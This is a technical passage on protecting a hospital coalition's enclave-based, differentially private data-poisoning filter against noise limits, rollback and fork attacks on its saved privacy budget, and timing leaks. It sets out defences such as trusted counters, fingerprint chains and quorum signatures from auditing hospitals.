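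Stored verdicts are therefore useful mainly when an honest contributor resubmits the same data. The sparse vector technique doesn't rely on stored verdicts, because it treats a near-copy as a new submission, and its privacy guarantee covers any series of submissions until the limit on rejections is reached.

Noise also does not reduce the harm from poison that the filter accepts. A mislabelled scan with 200 genuine neighbours, for example, will almost always pass. Noise even lets through some poison that an exact filter would stop. With standard noise, a record with ten fewer neighbours than required passes 5.4 percent of the time. Someone with 20 accounts, each with its own noise and one permitted rejection, would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one such record accepted.

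### What the enclave must remember after a restart

An enclave loses its memory when it crashes or shuts down. If it drew a new noisy threshold and allowed another rejection after each restart, ten restarts would raise the total ε from 1 to 11. So it has to save its spent budget, noisy threshold and stored verdicts on a disk that belongs to the machine's owner.

Encryption prevents the owner from reading or changing the saved file, but not from putting back an older copy. This is called a rollback attack. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a defence against such attacks, gives the example of an enclave that limits password guesses. An attacker can crash the enclave, restore the disk to its state before the guess counter went up, and repeat this to guess without limit.

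Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) carried out the attack on noisy answers in *Elephants Do Not Forget*. Their enclave answered questions about 1,000 people's ages and incomes and saved its encrypted budget in a file. Whenever the budget ran out, the attacker restarted the program with the original file. This allowed the attacker to ask each question up to ten times and average the answers, which reduced the error because the noise cancelled out. An owner can also create a fork by starting two enclaves from the same file, so that each can use the full budget.

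Hardware alone does not solve this. Early versions of Intel's SGX enclaves included trusted counters that could only go up, but most recent enclave hardware has none, as Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery system for groups of enclaves that vote on shared decisions, notes that a node restored to an old state could vote twice. An enclave needs a trusted place outside the machine to record its latest state, such as a separate security chip or a group of other enclaves.

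*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine, confirms changes with the trusted party in batches, and the machine's owner can undo any change not yet confirmed. If a filter permits only one or three rejections, the enclave should therefore confirm every verdict separately.

The order of the steps matters too. Jin and colleagues' system calculates an answer, saves it with the reduced budget, updates the trusted record and only then sends the answer. After a crash, it resends the saved answer instead of drawing new noise. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, object that an owner can time the enclave's calculation and kill the program before it saves anything. The owner can repeat this as often as it likes without using any budget.

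Running time can reveal a lot about the training data. In a simplified test with an ε of 0.1, Kirschte and colleagues used only the training time to detect one extra record 29 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. At that false-positive rate, an ε of 0.1 should allow a true-positive rate of only about 0.22 percent. The datasets had only about three records, so one more made an unusually large difference. Still, a filter that takes longer when a submission has more neighbours would also leak information through its running time, however much noise it added to the verdict.

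Their system therefore updates the trusted record before it calculates anything. Applied to the hospitals' filter, it would work like this:

1. Hospital A sends a submission.
2. The enclave combines the submission with a fingerprint of everything it has received before, and computes a new fingerprint from both.
3. It writes the new fingerprint to the trusted record.
4. It calculates the verdict, saves it with the remaining budget and sends it to A.

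If the enclave crashes during the last step, it can repeat the calculation only for the same submission, because any other submission would produce a different fingerprint. It also reuses the same random numbers, so the repeat gives the same verdict.

Reusing random numbers is safe only with this restriction. Otherwise, if the owner is working with hospital A and can restart the enclave from an old copy, A can send one record before the restart and a different one after it, and both get the same noise. If one passes and the other fails, A knows for certain which has more neighbours, as in the faulty version that added no noise to the counts. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, describe a similar attack in federated learning, where the server repeats a round with different participants and subtracts the results.

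In this design, the participants replace the trusted record. The enclave produces a chain of signed statements, each containing a fingerprint of the one before, and a random group of clients checks each step. A client refuses to sign for the same point in the history twice, so an owner who goes back to an old state can't get enough signatures to continue. When a tenth of the clients are corrupt and a tenth drop out, about 129 clients are enough to check each step.

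Five hospitals could all act as auditors, with the enclave requiring signatures from four of them to approve a version of the history. Any two groups of four share at least three hospitals, and at least two of those are honest if only one hospital is dishonest. If three signatures were enough, two groups could approve different versions, and the only hospital in both groups might be the dishonest one. Requiring four signatures would also let the filter keep working with one hospital offline. This scheme is an inference from Takagi and Hasegawa's design, which they built for large numbers of clients.

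The coalition will sometimes have a good reason to restore an earlier filter, such as when an update rejects every record from one brand of scanner. REBOUND, a system built by Burke and colleagues, allows authorised rollbacks and records who made each change, and why, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. In their tests on software releases, it added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5 percent to the time taken by longer ones. The hospitals could use such a log to restore an old filter, but the rollback must not reset the budget already used, because anyone who saw the earlier verdicts would still know them.
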